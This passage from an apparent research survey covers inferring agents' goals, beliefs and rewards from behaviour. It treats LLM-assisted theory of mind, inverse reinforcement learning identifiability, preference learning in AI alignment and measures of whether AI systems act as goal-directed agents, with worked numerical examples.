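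The difficulty is getting the right hypothesis onto the list of candidates, since it needs very little prior probability once it is there. If "first-aid box" makes each of her turns 90 per cent likely, a prior of 1 per cent is enough for its probability to reach 98 per cent by the fifth junction.

### Explanations written as programs

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, write each hypothesis as a short Python program, because a programming language can express far more tasks than anyone could list. Given a scene, the program works out which objects matter and sets goals, an order and constraints. One such program has the meaning "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order", and it applies whether there are two utensils or ten. The method has four steps:

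1. The robot records between one and three demonstrations, and software reconstructs the objects, their positions and relations such as "in" and "on".
2. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes programs that might describe the task.
3. A planning program scores each proposal. It rejects any task that the demonstration didn't complete and looks for other plans that would have completed it. It then applies the Boltzmann rule twice, to the person's choice of plan and to how efficiently she carried it out.
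4. The vision-language model receives the scores and a note of what went wrong, keeps the best programs and revises the rest. After several rounds, the robot uses the program with the highest score to plan in new scenes.

The score also favours specific programs. Suppose a person keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster. If only one in 50 of the efficient ways to move it there would keep it upright, a program that requires an upright mug gets 50 times the likelihood of one that doesn't. Without this correction, vague programs would score too highly, since almost any demonstration satisfies them.

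Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 simulated tasks with coloured shapes. Some were purely spatial, while others added conditions. In one conditional task, the circles belong in the top right corner if the scene contains a triangle, and the boxes belong there if it doesn't. The table shows how often the resulting behaviour was correct in new scenes. In the comparison method, the same kind of model revises its own programs without the planning program's scores.

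| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planning scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial with conditions | 3 | 24% | 14% |

When the method used the scores, two more demonstrations nearly doubled its success rate on spatial tasks, but they barely changed it without the scores. On a real robot arm, the method found the right program for three of four tasks, while the version without scores found none. The method's plans for new scenes were correct 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Four tasks are too few to show how widely these results hold.

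The programs' final weights add up to one, but they are only rough posteriors. The planning program estimates each likelihood from a limited sample of plans. The vision-language model also revises its proposals using the scores, so the same demonstrations affect both which programs are listed and how much weight each gets. Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure doesn't make the corrections that a proper sampling method would. Their tests check whether the right program comes first or near the top. They don't measure calibration, that is, whether hypotheses given a probability of 70 per cent are true about 70 per cent of the time.

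### Mental states proposed by a language model

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to questions about people in stories and videos. A language model identifies the events, selects the relevant mental states and generates a few possibilities for each. It also estimates conditional probabilities, such as the chance of an action given a belief and a goal. The program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

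In one story, a florist, Kavya, sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange a bouquet with them. AutoToM first includes only the state of the roses, what she saw and what she believes. It gives a 50 per cent probability that she believes the roses are fresh, because it has not established whether she saw the damage. It then adds her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so Kavya's action is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

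AutoToM decides whether to extend a model by calculating its utility:

utility = −(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of mental states)

Entropy measures uncertainty. With two possible answers, it is 0 if one is certain and 0.693 if they are equally likely. The number α sets how much complexity lowers a model's utility. Kavya's first model has a utility of −0.693 − 0.04, or −0.733, which is below the required −0.693, so the program tries a larger model. If adding mental states doesn't help, it includes earlier events.

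The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five sets of test questions. AutoToM and SimToM both use GPT-4o. SimToM prompts a language model to take the character's perspective.

| Test | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Pro | SimToM | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 71.9 | 79.9 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.3 | 77.5 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 62.2 | 47.6 | 81.4 |
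| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 57.5 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| Average | 63.4 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 80.9 |

AutoToM's largest gain is on MMToM-QA, which has very long descriptions of people looking for things in a flat. On BigToM's short stories, it hardly beats Gemini. Newer language models might also need less help than the ones tested.

The probabilities behind AutoToM's answers may be unreliable, because its utility formula rewards certainty whether or not the evidence justifies it. If Kavya's story left the matter open, 50 per cent would be correct, but AutoToM would keep changing the model to get a more certain answer. Zhang and colleagues also admit that the language model's likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

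*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) provides better evidence on calibration by comparing the whole distribution with an exact Bayesian answer. In its version of the food-truck experiment, an agent can see that a Chinese restaurant is open but walks on until it can see a Japanese one, then turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes and estimated the probability of each possible move under every hypothesis.

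When the Japanese restaurant was closed, the hypothesis that the agent prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican had a posterior probability of 48 per cent. When it was open, the same hypothesis had 0.3 per cent, and three hypotheses on which the agent has no strong preference had 42 per cent in total. GPT-4o failed to distinguish the two cases in this way when asked for the posterior directly, giving the Japanese-first hypothesis 1 per cent when the restaurant was closed and 2 per cent when it was open.

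Gelpí and colleagues then fixed the list of hypotheses and tested ten routes with seven language models. The posteriors correlated with the exact ones at 0.94 with GPT-4o and at least 0.55 with every model. When asked directly, none of the models produced a significant correlation. Correlation can miss overconfidence, but the researchers also measured the distance between the distributions, and the full method had the smallest or joint smallest distance for six of the seven models. The estimated posteriors can therefore be close to the true ones, at least when the list is fixed and the agent behaves as the exact model assumes.

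The link with Bayes' rule is weaker when the actions are also open-ended. In another test, Carol tries to work out her colleague Alice's favourite food from four meals, although illness or a lack of choice dictates three of them. The language model predicts six possible meals on each occasion. If Alice's real choice isn't among them, the program uses a score for how similar the descriptions of the real and predicted meals are, which isn't a likelihood. The method still gave 37 per cent to Alice's true tastes, Thai and Indian food, compared with 5 per cent for the language model alone, which mostly concluded that she liked plain food.

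*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar substitute in a robot that helps a person build a structure without knowing her target. A language model predicts what she would do for each possible target and rates how well each prediction matches her actual moves. These ratings replace likelihoods, though nothing guarantees that they are proportional to the true likelihoods. The human–robot pairs finished in fewer steps with this inference than without it, but only five people took part.

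A language model can propose hypotheses that no programmer thought of, but it draws them from what its training text makes plausible. Gelpí and colleagues warn that some may be stereotypes. Bayes' rule would not remove a stereotype that happened to fit the behaviour. A language model could also omit the explanation involving the first-aid box.

### Networks that learn to predict agents

An observer can also learn what agents are like from many examples, without a planning model. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict what an agent would do next from brief observations of its behaviour. Once the network has been trained on many agents, its fixed weights act as a prior for agents in general, and its summary of the agent being observed acts as a posterior.

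In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities. In some populations, agents each nearly always repeated one action, while in others they varied a lot. If a new agent moves left once, Bayes' rule gives a 96 per cent chance that it will move left next time in the most habitual population and a 25 per cent chance in the most variable one. ToMnet's predictions came close to the exact Bayesian ones, although nobody had programmed the formula into it. This is good evidence that a network's outputs can be posterior probabilities.

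The network's outputs are posteriors only for the population in its training data. A network trained on habitual agents made worse predictions about variable ones, and vice versa. Leaving a type of agent out of the training data therefore causes the same problem as leaving out a hypothesis. With the figures above, an observer used to habitual agents would be 96 per cent sure of something that has a 25 per cent chance. When the training data included both populations, the network learned to tell them apart.

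ToMnet could also produce hypotheses that its designers had not considered. In a later experiment, it observed agents that could see their surroundings but had no memory, and sorted them into two groups. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that one group explored mazes by following the left-hand wall and the other by following the right-hand wall. They had given the network no information about either habit, but the groups were only regions in its internal summary until people worked out what they meant.

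Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* by training a network to output explicit estimates of the agent's preferences and beliefs. Their simulated pedestrians walk between 24 places of six kinds, and some wrongly believe that certain places are closed. The network predicts a pedestrian's destination from these estimates and her current walk, so a user can change an estimate and see how the prediction changes. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's preferences with a liking for another kind of place, the predicted probability of going to such a place rose by 13 to 34 percentage points on average.

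On pedestrians with new combinations of false beliefs, the network predicted the right destination 34 per cent of the time after half the walk and 52 per cent after all of it. A similar network that did not have to go through the explicit estimates scored 28 and 44 per cent. A Bayesian planner that correctly assumed the pedestrians took nearly the shortest routes scored 34 and 94 per cent. The first network did badly after the full walk because it averages over the whole walk, which dilutes the information about where the walk ended.

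The network's estimates of beliefs were poor. The F1 score for places that a pedestrian thought were closed was only 0.33, and a version with no belief estimates predicted destinations about equally well. The belief estimates are also unreliable as probabilities, because the training weights errors about open and closed places unequally to make up for the rarity of closed ones. There is more reason to trust the network's probabilities for destinations, because its training rewards probabilities that match the true frequencies, but Doering and colleagues report its accuracy and not its calibration. The predefined sets of goals and beliefs make the network's hypotheses readable, but Doering and colleagues state that it cannot learn any goals or beliefs outside those sets.

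### Asking a language model for the goal

The most direct method is to describe the situation to a language model and ask what the agent wants. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models a description of the possible actions, the starting state, a list of goals and some of the agent's actions. "Zero-shot" means that the models received no worked examples. Each model had to score every goal between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, then name the goal or goals with the highest score and explain its reasoning. The problems had about 14 candidate goals on average, and the true goal was always among them.

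The table shows how often the true goal was among those named. The comparison method counts how many of each goal's landmarks, or unavoidable steps, the agent has completed.

| Method | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | 100% seen | Goals named at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 4.1 |
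| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% | 0.1 |

GPT-OSS led early partly because it named nearly five goals at a time. Its later results are more impressive, because by the end it named only 1.3 goals on average and was nearly always right. GPT-4o was no more accurate with the complete record than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relies on general knowledge of which goals are plausible and does not use new evidence. Qwen often gave no answer.

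The scores add up to one, but they are not computed from a prior and a likelihood. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case it identified facts that distinguished some goals from others, then scored all the goals equally. Gusmão and colleagues also found that all four models were overconfident when they had seen few actions, and that they paid less attention to goals in the middle of the list. A posterior cannot depend on the order of the hypotheses. But these findings come from reading the models' explanations, and the study does not measure calibration numerically.

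The prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. The models had to give the scores before the explanation, so they couldn't use the written explanation to work out the scores. They also weren't told that some actions were missing from the record, and Qwen rejected some records as impossible because of the gaps.

### An unknown fact about the environment

Sometimes the observer is missing a fact about the world rather than about the agent. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, gives the example of someone who has never heard of a postal service and sees a person post a letter. Dropping a sealed envelope into a box and walking away serves no goal that this observer knows of. Uchiyama argues that failing to find an explanation is a cue to stop looking for hidden mental states and consider hidden workings of the environment, where perhaps things put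 in the box end up somewhere else. Uchiyama calls this inference "theory of environment" and suggests that it encourages people to try new behaviour.

The proposal is short and theoretical, with no experiment. A strange private goal would explain the letter too, but it would belong to one person, unlike a fact about the environment, which affects everyone. Suppose one person in 100 has a private reason to put letters in boxes, and the observer gives a hidden delivery system a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. If both explain the action equally well, then after one person posts a letter, a private reason is ten times as probable as the delivery system. After a second, unrelated person posts one, the delivery system is ten times as probable, because the prior probability that both people have private reasons is only 1 in 10,000. This reasoning fails if the second person was just copying the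 first.

Uchiyama holds that theory of mind and inverse reinforcement learning search only among known goals. This is less true of methods that use a language model, since the model could propose a delivery system as easily as a new goal. However, its training text describes postal services, and it might do worse with a mechanism that nobody has described. Rational Inverse Reasoning can invent new tasks, but its planning program has a fixed model of what actions do, so it could not discover where the letter goes. Uchiyama also holds that the observer could not confirm a guess about the delivery system by thinking alone, and would have to post a letter and see what happens.

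## What behaviour alone cannot settle

An observer with a complete list of hypotheses and unlimited data may still find that several fit equally well. When two hypotheses give every action the same probability, only their priors can separate them. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much of a reward function is identifiable from an agent's complete policy under three common agent models: perfect optimality, the action-based Boltzmann rule and maximum causal entropy.

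### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The simplest ambiguity is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour if the observer assumes the agent is perfectly rational. The Boltzmann rule removes this problem, because under it an agent with nothing to gain would choose each action equally often. The student in the earlier example moves from the library to the café 71 per cent of the time, which is incompatible with a zero reward.

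However, the Boltzmann rule has an ambiguity of its own, because it uses only the product of β and the cost. In the coffee-and-tea example, with β at 1, the maximum entropy model gave the colleague a 73 per cent chance of turning left if she wanted coffee and 52 per cent if she wanted tea. Both figures stay the same if every cost is ten times as high and β is 0.1. Her choices therefore cannot show whether she hates walking and chooses carelessly or barely minds walking and chooses carefully.

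This makes no difference to forecasts or to her own trade-offs. If she minds a flight of stairs as much as 20 metres of corridor, that is true on any scale. It matters when the observer compares people. Suppose a second colleague takes the shorter route to the coffee machine 88 per cent of the time, so that β times the difference in cost is 2 for him and 1 for her. He may mind the extra distance twice as much, or he may just pay more attention. A manager who wants to give the desk nearest the machine to whoever minds the walk more can't tell which of them that is from the routes they take.

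Shaping is a less obvious ambiguity. Programmers sometimes add rewards for progress to help a program learn faster, and in 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to do this without changing which policies are optimal:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state she enters, and the potential Φ can assign any number to each state. For example, the student has a discount factor of 0.9 and values an hour in the café at 1 and an hour in the library at 0. If the café has a potential of 20 and the library 0, the rewards change as follows.

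| What she does | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spends an hour in the café, then stays | 1 | −1 |
| Spends an hour in the café, then leaves | 1 | −19 |
| Spends an hour in the library, then goes to the café | 0 | 18 |
| Spends an hour in the library, then stays | 0 | 0 |

Under the shaped reward, she dislikes every hour in the café, but she loves going there and dreads leaving. She still behaves exactly as she does under the original reward. Staying in the café forever is worth 10 under the original reward, and leaving for an hour before coming back for good is worth 9.1. Under the shaped reward, these are worth −10 and −10.9. The difference is 0.9 in both cases, so the Boltzmann rule gives the same probabilities.

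Shaping doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, because the extra rewards cancel along any path except for the potential of the starting state. The agent gains each later state's potential when she enters it and loses the same discounted amount when she leaves. She loses the starting state's potential whatever she does.

An observer can reject the shaped reward by assuming, as Ng and Russell did, that rewards depend only on where the student is. But this assumption also rules out the possibility that the student dislikes moving.

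When outcomes depend on chance, different rewards can also give an action the same expected reward. In the airport example, catching the flight was worth 10 and the taxi arrived in time nine times out of ten, for an expected reward of 9. It would also be 9 if catching the flight by taxi were worth nothing and missing it were worth 90. If a missed flight has the same value however the traveller gets to the airport, an observer can rule this out by offering her a bus that is late half the time. A traveller who wanted to miss the flight would take the bus, which would be worth 45 to her. But a reward function may also depend on the action, and then offering the bus doesn't rule out the second explanation.

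Skalse and Abate prove that, if the observer knows β, shaping and this redistribution of rewards among chance outcomes are the only ambiguities under the Boltzmann rule. The same is true of maximum causal entropy. A perfectly optimal agent reveals less, because her behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. If a Boltzmann student with a β of 1 goes to the café 71 per cent of the time, the observer can infer that going is worth 0.9 more to her than staying. If a perfectly optimal student always goes, the observer can infer only that going is worth more to her.

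As long as nothing else changes, the ambiguities under the Boltzmann rule are harmless, because all the reward functions that fit the agent's policy rank every possible policy in the same order.

### New surroundings and wrong assumptions

Suppose a robot learns the shaped reward and uses it to plan the student's day, but with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9. Staying in the café forever is then worth −20, while leaving for the library and staying there is worth −19. The robot takes her out of the café and keeps her in the library, the opposite of what she wants. If the café had a potential of 100, a discount factor of just 0.91 would cause the same mistake.

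Skalse and Abate show that this problem is general. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, the maximum. They prove that if the discount factor or the effects of actions change at all, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old behaviour are at a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to it, in the new setting. For the discount factor, this requires only that the agent's actions make some difference to what happens.

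These are worst cases. The example needed a student who gets 18 from walking into a café and loses 19 by walking out, and most observers would give such a student a very low prior. But they would be relying on that prior to reject the explanation, because no amount of data from the original setting can rule it out.

The agent model may also be wrong. If the observer gets only β wrong, the inferred rewards are too large or too small by a constant factor, and the order of the policies stays correct. According to Skalse and Abate, this is the only error in the Boltzmann model that always preserves the order. If the observer needs only the best policy, not the whole order, many more errors are harmless, as long as the agent takes each action sometimes and the best ones most often.

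An error in the discount factor can have a much larger effect. Suppose a person is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another reward 50 steps away. The later reward must be 194 if her discount factor is 0.9, but only 13 if it is 0.95. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions, the distance between the inferred and the true reward function can still be 0.5 or more.

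Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy. An agent with a very slight preference for going left may turn left 50.1 per cent of the time, but if she does so in only 49.9 per cent of a sample, she will appear to prefer going right. This result is less worrying because the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which Skalse and Abate accept few agents are likely to have.

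*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview of this line of work, says that IRL may be a feasible way to learn people's preferences if the error in the inferred reward is roughly proportional to the error in the agent model. If it isn't, researchers should probably give up on IRL for this purpose. The proofs show that the errors aren't guaranteed to be proportional, but they don't show what usually happens. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan with agent models from behavioural psychology, in which wrong models could cause large errors but better models reduced them.

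### Maximisers and minimisers

In the coffee-and-tea example, the observer can also change the sign of every cost and of β. Under this explanation, the colleague likes walking but tends to choose the option she likes least. The product of β and the cost is the same as before, so she still turns left with probability 73 per cent if she wants coffee. Scaling the costs by ten made no practical difference, but changing the signs would lead a helpful observer to send her the long way round.

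Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general argument about any observer who doesn't know how rational the agent is:

1. Behaviour is the output of an agent model applied to a reward function.
2. An observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation still knows only this output.
3. For any reward function, there is an agent model that produces the same output.
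4. A preference for simple explanations does not pick out the intended pair of agent model and reward function.

It follows that behaviour and simplicity together cannot establish what the agent wants.

The first premise is how IRL and Bayesian theory of mind already describe agents. The second is a concession to the observer, who normally sees far less. The third is easy to prove, because an agent model may ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. Such an agent could want anything. For a student who always goes to the café, the possible pairs include:

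| Agent model | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Pursues rewards, with ordinary human biases | Values the café |
| Does the reverse of the model above | The exact opposite of the reward above |
| Follows a fixed policy whatever the rewards | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |

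The fourth premise is surprising because a preference for simple hypotheses usually rules out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any program for a pair can be turned into a program for the agent's policy by adding a short instruction that applies the agent model to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs in the table are the policy plus a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum complexity. The second pair is the first plus an instruction to reverse both parts, so the two are about equally complex.

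Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is much more complex than the minimum, because it has to separate what a person wants from the effects of her biases and quantify both. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A policy includes the prices people would pay, but not how much of each price is due to the bias. People also disagree about this kind of question. In a 1984 study, for instance, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. But this part of the argument is a conjecture, supported mostly by qualitative evidence.

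The conjecture matters because, in the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If reversing the intended pair takes ten more bits, the reversed pair starts out about 1,000 times less probable. If the intended pair were also the shortest, simplicity would give the observer some reason to prefer it. However, the lengths depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. If they are right about human biases, the pairs with a fixed policy or made-up rewards are shorter than the intended one by far more than ten bits.

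None of this is a problem for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that discusses the paper, compares the case to two scientific theories that always make the same predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, and either can be used for forecasts. But the choice matters to a helper, who should take the student to the café under one reward function and keep her away under its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the helper follows, the loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst loss any policy could cause.

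### Attempts to break the tie

Watching the agent in more environments can resolve several of the earlier ambiguities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that combining data from different environments narrows down the reward function of an agent who follows the maximum causal entropy model. Amin and Singh showed that if an observer sees what an optimal agent does under every possible set of transition probabilities, only the scale of the rewards and an added constant remain unknown. But the two students in the first two rows of the table would act alike in every environment, so observing them in more environments cannot distinguish them.

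Another option is to change the measure of simplicity. A program that tries every action to see which one matches the policy is short but slow, so the observer could penalise running time as well as length. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that the pair with the fixed policy is as fast as the policy itself, and that a small change to the programs makes the other two pairs nearly as fast. The observer could also require the agent model and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture in which the student follows a fixed policy in half of all situations and pursues made-up rewards in the rest.

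The observer may already know something about the agent's biases. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to improve an agent model. One is to add more detail by hand, as Evans and colleagues did with temptation. The other is to learn the model from data, which Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019. They learned the agent model and the reward function in separate steps, and Skalse and Abate report that Shah's group found significant practical difficulties.

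To learn the agent model first, the observer must either know the rewards in some tasks or start by assuming that the agent roughly follows the Boltzmann rule. Known rewards can distinguish the maximiser from the minimiser. Suppose the observer knows that the colleague wants coffee and dislikes walking, and she takes the shorter route on seven days out of ten. This favours a β of 1 over a β of −1 by 55 to 1. The observer can then use the positive β on days when her aim is unknown. But if the observer learned that she wanted coffee by watching her, the observer had already assumed that she tries to get what she wants.

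A starting assumption plays a similar role. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method that starts with the Boltzmann rule as a flexible model of the agent, then adapts the model to the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases. They call it a promising first try. A program that starts from a maximiser will probably reach a biased maximiser before a minimiser, but the data don't require this.

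A related proposal assumes that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, so that many biases are sensible shortcuts. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend this assumption as a way to limit which mistakes an observer considers, because a list of known biases may leave out an important one and a method that learns biases may learn the wrong ones. The assumption would rule out agents who work against their own aims. Armstrong and Mindermann are less hopeful, because a bias may have been a sensible shortcut only in the environment where people evolved, and for promoting evolutionary fitness rather than people's own goals.

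The observer could also look for evidence beyond behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to decide whether to call his bet or fold. Her full house loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

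If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code and see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or when they are bad. Her move doesn't show either of these. But reading the code helps only if a variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and human brains have no labelled variables. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in practice an observer could find out what Alice wants by watching her when she knows Bob's cards, but they add that this relies on assumptions about how people pursue their aims. Asking her what she wants also relies on such assumptions, because her answer is behaviour too, and an agent that perfectly minimises its own reward would give the wrong answer.

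Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. They compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. People regularly judge what others want and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

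This makes the result less alarming than it first appears. The assumption that people usually try to get what they want excludes the minimiser, and hardly anyone would dispute it. It helps much less with Evans and colleagues' smoker who wishes she could quit. One observer may say that she wants to smoke but talks as if she didn't, while another may say that she wants to quit but gives in to temptation. Both accept that she tries to get what she wants, but they disagree about which part of her behaviour is the mistake.

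### Assumptions in the library and the prior

Plan recognition appears to avoid the problem. A goal recogniser has a short list of goals, so the observer does not have to choose among shaped or rescaled versions of a reward function. The plan library also excludes the explanation that someone boils water because they hate tea and always do the opposite of what they want.

But whoever wrote the library had already decided which actions serve which goals. Ramírez and Geffner's method needs no recipes, but it still assumes that β is positive and that the list contains the right goals. Suppose someone added "stay away from the coffee machine" to the list and allowed β to be negative. If this goal with a negative β always predicted the same steps as wanting coffee with a positive β, an observer who gave the first explanation a prior of 1 per cent and the second 99 per cent would still give the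 first 1 per cent after a thousand trips to the machine.

This rarely matters if the observer only wants to predict the next step, but it matters for software such as the kitchen robot, which acts on the person's supposed goal. Its designer has to be right about what people are trying to do. That is easy when someone boils water in a kitchen and harder when someone keeps visiting an online casino.

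Bayesian theory of mind adds beliefs, so there are more ways to explain the same action. A woman who goes to the cupboard may want a biscuit and think there are some inside. Or she may want to avoid biscuits and think they are somewhere else. The model of Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues limits these combinations by tying beliefs to what the agent can see. If the woman opens the cupboard, sees biscuits and comes back for more every afternoon, the second explanation soon becomes very unlikely, because it would require her to misread what is in front of her, and the model assumes that she doesn't.

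Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is not a problem for Bayesian theory of mind as a theory of how people understand each other, because an accurate model of human observers should include their mistaken assumptions. Experiments on the theory could also help to find the normative assumptions people share. But people don't always agree, as the doughnut experiment showed, and a machine that copied the majority would adopt the majority's view of what counts as a mistake.

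### Reward functions and values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even if an observer solved all these problems and knew a person's true reward function, that function might not capture what she values. They criticise a common view in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. On this view, preferences adequately represent a person's values, a reward or utility function represents her preferences, and an AI system should satisfy those preferences.

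One of their objections is that people form preferences from reasons and values. Suppose the colleague drinks tea because she has promised her daughter to give up coffee. A reward function that ranks tea above coffee would fit every cup she drinks but leave out the promise. If her daughter releases her from the promise, she will go back to coffee, but the function will still predict tea. A defender can reply that a reward function could get both cases right if the state included whether the promise still holds. But somebody has to know that promises matter before adding them, much as somebody had to think of "coffee with sugar" in Jara-Ettinger's example.

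Their other main objection is that some values may have no common scale. Suppose the colleague has two job offers, one with more interesting work and one near her elderly father, and she cannot say that either is better. If people in her position choose each job half of the time, an observer who uses the Boltzmann rule will infer that the two have equal rewards. A small rise in salary for one job should then make it more popular. Yet she may find the decision just as hard as before, which would not happen if the jobs had been equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with several numbers or a range of values, so that some pairs of options have no ranking.

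They conclude that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standard of conduct that people would expect of a good assistant and that everyone affected could agree on. Such an assistant would not try to maximise a score for the colleague's whole life, and might help her think through the two jobs without choosing for her. It would still have to infer many of her aims from what she does, such as whether she wants coffee or tea when she gets up for a drink. A simple reward function may be good enough for inferring which drink she wants.

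## Explaining the behaviour of AI systems

Before an observer compares the goals that might explain an AI system's behaviour, it makes sense to ask whether any goal explains it better than a fixed rule would. A colleague who gets up from her desk presumably wants something, and the observer only has to find out what. An AI system may have no goal at all and follow a fixed rule, as a lift does when it stops at the floor whose button somebody pressed. In that case, no goal on the observer's list is the right explanation.

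### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to judge whether a system is better described as an agent or as a mechanism. The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can predict a thing's behaviour either from its mechanism or by taking the intentional stance, which means treating it as if it acted rationally on beliefs and desires. Physics works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path curves. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

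Orseau and colleagues call a system an agent if a goal describes it best and a device if a rule from inputs to outputs does. With equal priors, the probability that it is an agent is:

P(agent | actions) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

M(agent) is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over every goal on a list and every possible error rate. An agent with error rate ε takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε. M(device) is the same kind of average, taken over rules instead of goals. In the grid world, a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons, and the balloons are the possible goals. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it.

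Suppose the triangle makes ten moves along a straight corridor. Each is the only best move towards the magenta balloon and a bad move towards the other three. Averaged over all error rates, the probability of ten best moves in a row is 1/11. Magenta is one of four goals, so M(agent) is about 1/44. The device needs only one habit, "keep going", and M(device) is 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 87 per cent. If the corridor turns a corner halfway, the device needs separate habits for going right, meeting the wall and going up. M(device) then falls to 1/7,840, and the probability that the triangle is an agent rises to over 99 per cent.

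Orseau and colleagues' own examples include these:

| Behaviour | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Makes 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the efficient one to the magenta balloon, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would probably not get there. In the last row, "device" wins only because "agent" is worse, which is a familiar weakness of comparing explanations only with each other. Treating all four directions as equally likely would give the random moves a probability about 20 times as high as the device explanation does.

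The result also depends on which goals are on the list and whether the agent's goal can change. When the triangle followed the walls, the device explanation won easily, but "stay close to a wall" was not among the four goals. In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation won if the agent had to keep one goal throughout, but the agent explanation won by a huge margin if the goal could change.

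### Measures of goal-directedness

Inverse reinforcement learning asks which goal a system is pursuing. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, adapt its maximum entropy version to ask how much a goal helps to predict the system at all. For a single decision among *n* actions, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is:

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log P(a | β) − log(1/n)]

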